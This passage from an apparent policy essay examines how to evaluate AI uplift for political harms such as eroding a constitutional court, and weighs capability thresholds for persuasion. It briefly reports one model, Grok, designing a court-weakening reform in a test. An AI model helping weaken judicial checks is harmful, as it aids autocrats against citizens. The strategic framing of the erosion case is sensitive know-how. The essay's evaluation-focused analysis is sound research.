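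In a small survey of people who had tried the index, 20 of 21 said they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. Emmerson and colleagues say that the index cannot certify a model as safe, but a reader who sees a B+ may not read that caveat.

### Distance to a specified harm

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) proposes a different test, which measures how much closer a capability brings a particular actor to a specified harm. In its metaphor, a gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible for that actor, and a ladder is what the actor can use to get there, such as money, staff, expertise, authority or an audience. Most actors already have part of the ladder, and AI may add some of the missing rungs. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

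An evaluation of this kind would report six things:

- the harm and the point at which it becomes feasible
- the actor and what that actor already has
- the obstacle that the model removes or weakens
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human involvement and physical limits that remain
- whether the same capability also helps the defence

This is a better question than whether a model scores 60% or 80%, because the same model can be useless to one person and decisive for another. CSIS's example from politics is that AI can write propaganda at scale but cannot supply the audience, which a head of government already has. The test's weakness is that nobody knows how to measure distance in politics, and CSIS applies the test in detail only to hacking, the life sciences, and nuclear and military systems.

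### An incumbent and the courts

Suppose a prime minister with 55% of the seats in parliament wants to stop the constitutional court from overturning his laws. He cannot amend the constitution, which takes two-thirds of the votes, so he looks for ordinary laws that would weaken the court, such as a lower retirement age for judges or new rules on which cases it may hear. Forethought suggests that advanced AI could help with such gradual erosion by providing political strategy and propaganda and by analysing legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

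| Link | In this case | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A majority, a justice ministry, a press office and a budget | Political scientists can describe this, but AI tests rarely include it |
| Capability | Find legal gaps, draft the laws, win over the public | Persuasion on real people, drafting in simulated votes, and nothing on finding constitutional gaps |
| Refusal | The model may decline to help | Yes, for public models: in Hall's test, Grok designed a similar reform and two other models resisted every direct request |
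| Uplift over human staff | The ministry already employs good lawyers | Not measured |
| Remaining checks | Judges, coalition partners, officials, the press, voters | Not by any test of a model |
| Harm | The court can no longer stop unlawful acts | Only afterwards, from what happens to the court |

Researchers have thus measured refusal and part of the capability. An invented example shows why the unmeasured steps matter. Suppose that, without AI, the ministry has a 90% chance of producing a workable law, parliament a 60% chance of passing it, the law a 30% chance of surviving the court's own review, and officials a 90% chance of carrying it out. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the plan works 15% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9). With AI, the first three chances rise to 99%, 62% and 40%, and the plan works 22% of the time. A benchmark of legal drafting would detect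 only the first change, which alone raises the plan's chance of success from 15% to 16%. Most of the increase comes from finding a law that the judges would feel unable to strike down, and no benchmark tests this.

Uplift could also come from speed. If the court can review two laws a month, it can keep up with a ministry whose staff can draft one. If AI lets the ministry draft five, the backlog grows by three laws every month. The opposition's lawyers and the judges' clerks could use AI too, which is CSIS's sixth point, but the government chooses when to act and the court can only respond.

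Researchers could measure some of this uplift by giving teams of constitutional lawyers an invented country's constitution and asking them to find lawful ways to weaken its court, with half of the teams using AI. A panel of retired judges who did not know which teams had used AI would then decide which proposals would survive a legal challenge. The study would cost little compared with the British persuasion study. However, the results would show prospective autocrats how to weaken a court, so the researchers would have to keep most of them private.

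The case also shows how narrow the present thresholds are. OpenAI tracks none of these capabilities. Google's threshold and the European code's entry on manipulation both concern changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. They might cover the publicity campaign or an attempt to manipulate a judge, but they are unlikely to cover the drafting of a statute that causes harm without persuading anyone.

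### The case for thresholds

The best argument for thresholds is that developers have set them in biology, where test results can also overstate real-world effects. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI systems from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. The written tests overstated what people could do in the laboratory, much as persuasion experiments may overstate a campaign's effect on voters. Developers kept their biology thresholds anyway, because proof of the danger might not come until there was an epidemic.

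A threshold can also trigger a closer review instead of a halt, and that review can include evidence that no benchmark supplies. Google already requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, when a model reaches a critical level. For a persuasive model, the safety case could describe who has access and how the company detects political campaigns run through its service. Much of the monitoring needed for this already exists, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company monitors frontier models across most internal and external uses.

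Thresholds also keep tests going. OpenAI promises to publish results for the categories it tracks when it releases a major model. Once OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the promise no longer covered it, and outsiders relied more on academic studies, which can take months.

### The case against

Opponents can reply that persuasion is not comparable to biology because false alarms about it do more harm. A false alarm about a virus protocol inconveniences a few researchers, while one about persuasion could restrict people who write speeches, teach, or urge smokers to quit, because they use the same skill as a propagandist. A developer can train a model to refuse a short list of dangerous laboratory methods, but no such list exists for persuasion. The developer would have to judge whose politics are manipulative, and few people would trust it to do that.

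Passing a threshold test can also mislead. In a post for the Bennett School, Turobov (2025) warns that current evaluations may create a false sense of readiness when governments use AI for political decisions, even in a limited advisory role. A developer's report of "below threshold for manipulation" could give the same false reassurance about the prime minister's lawyers, whom the test did not cover.

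For now, these objections seem to rule out a threshold for political strategy as a whole, because a threshold needs a score and the only one available measures forecasting. For persuasion, however, a rule could impose extra duties once a model beats professional canvassers by 5 points in a preregistered experiment. Judging by the British experiments, the leading models of early 2026 had probably already passed that mark. In the same study, limiting the AI to human length and speed removed its lead over coached debaters, which suggests a safeguard. A developer could impose similar limits on accounts that send political messages in bulk without restricting other users, but not on people who run an open model on their own computers.
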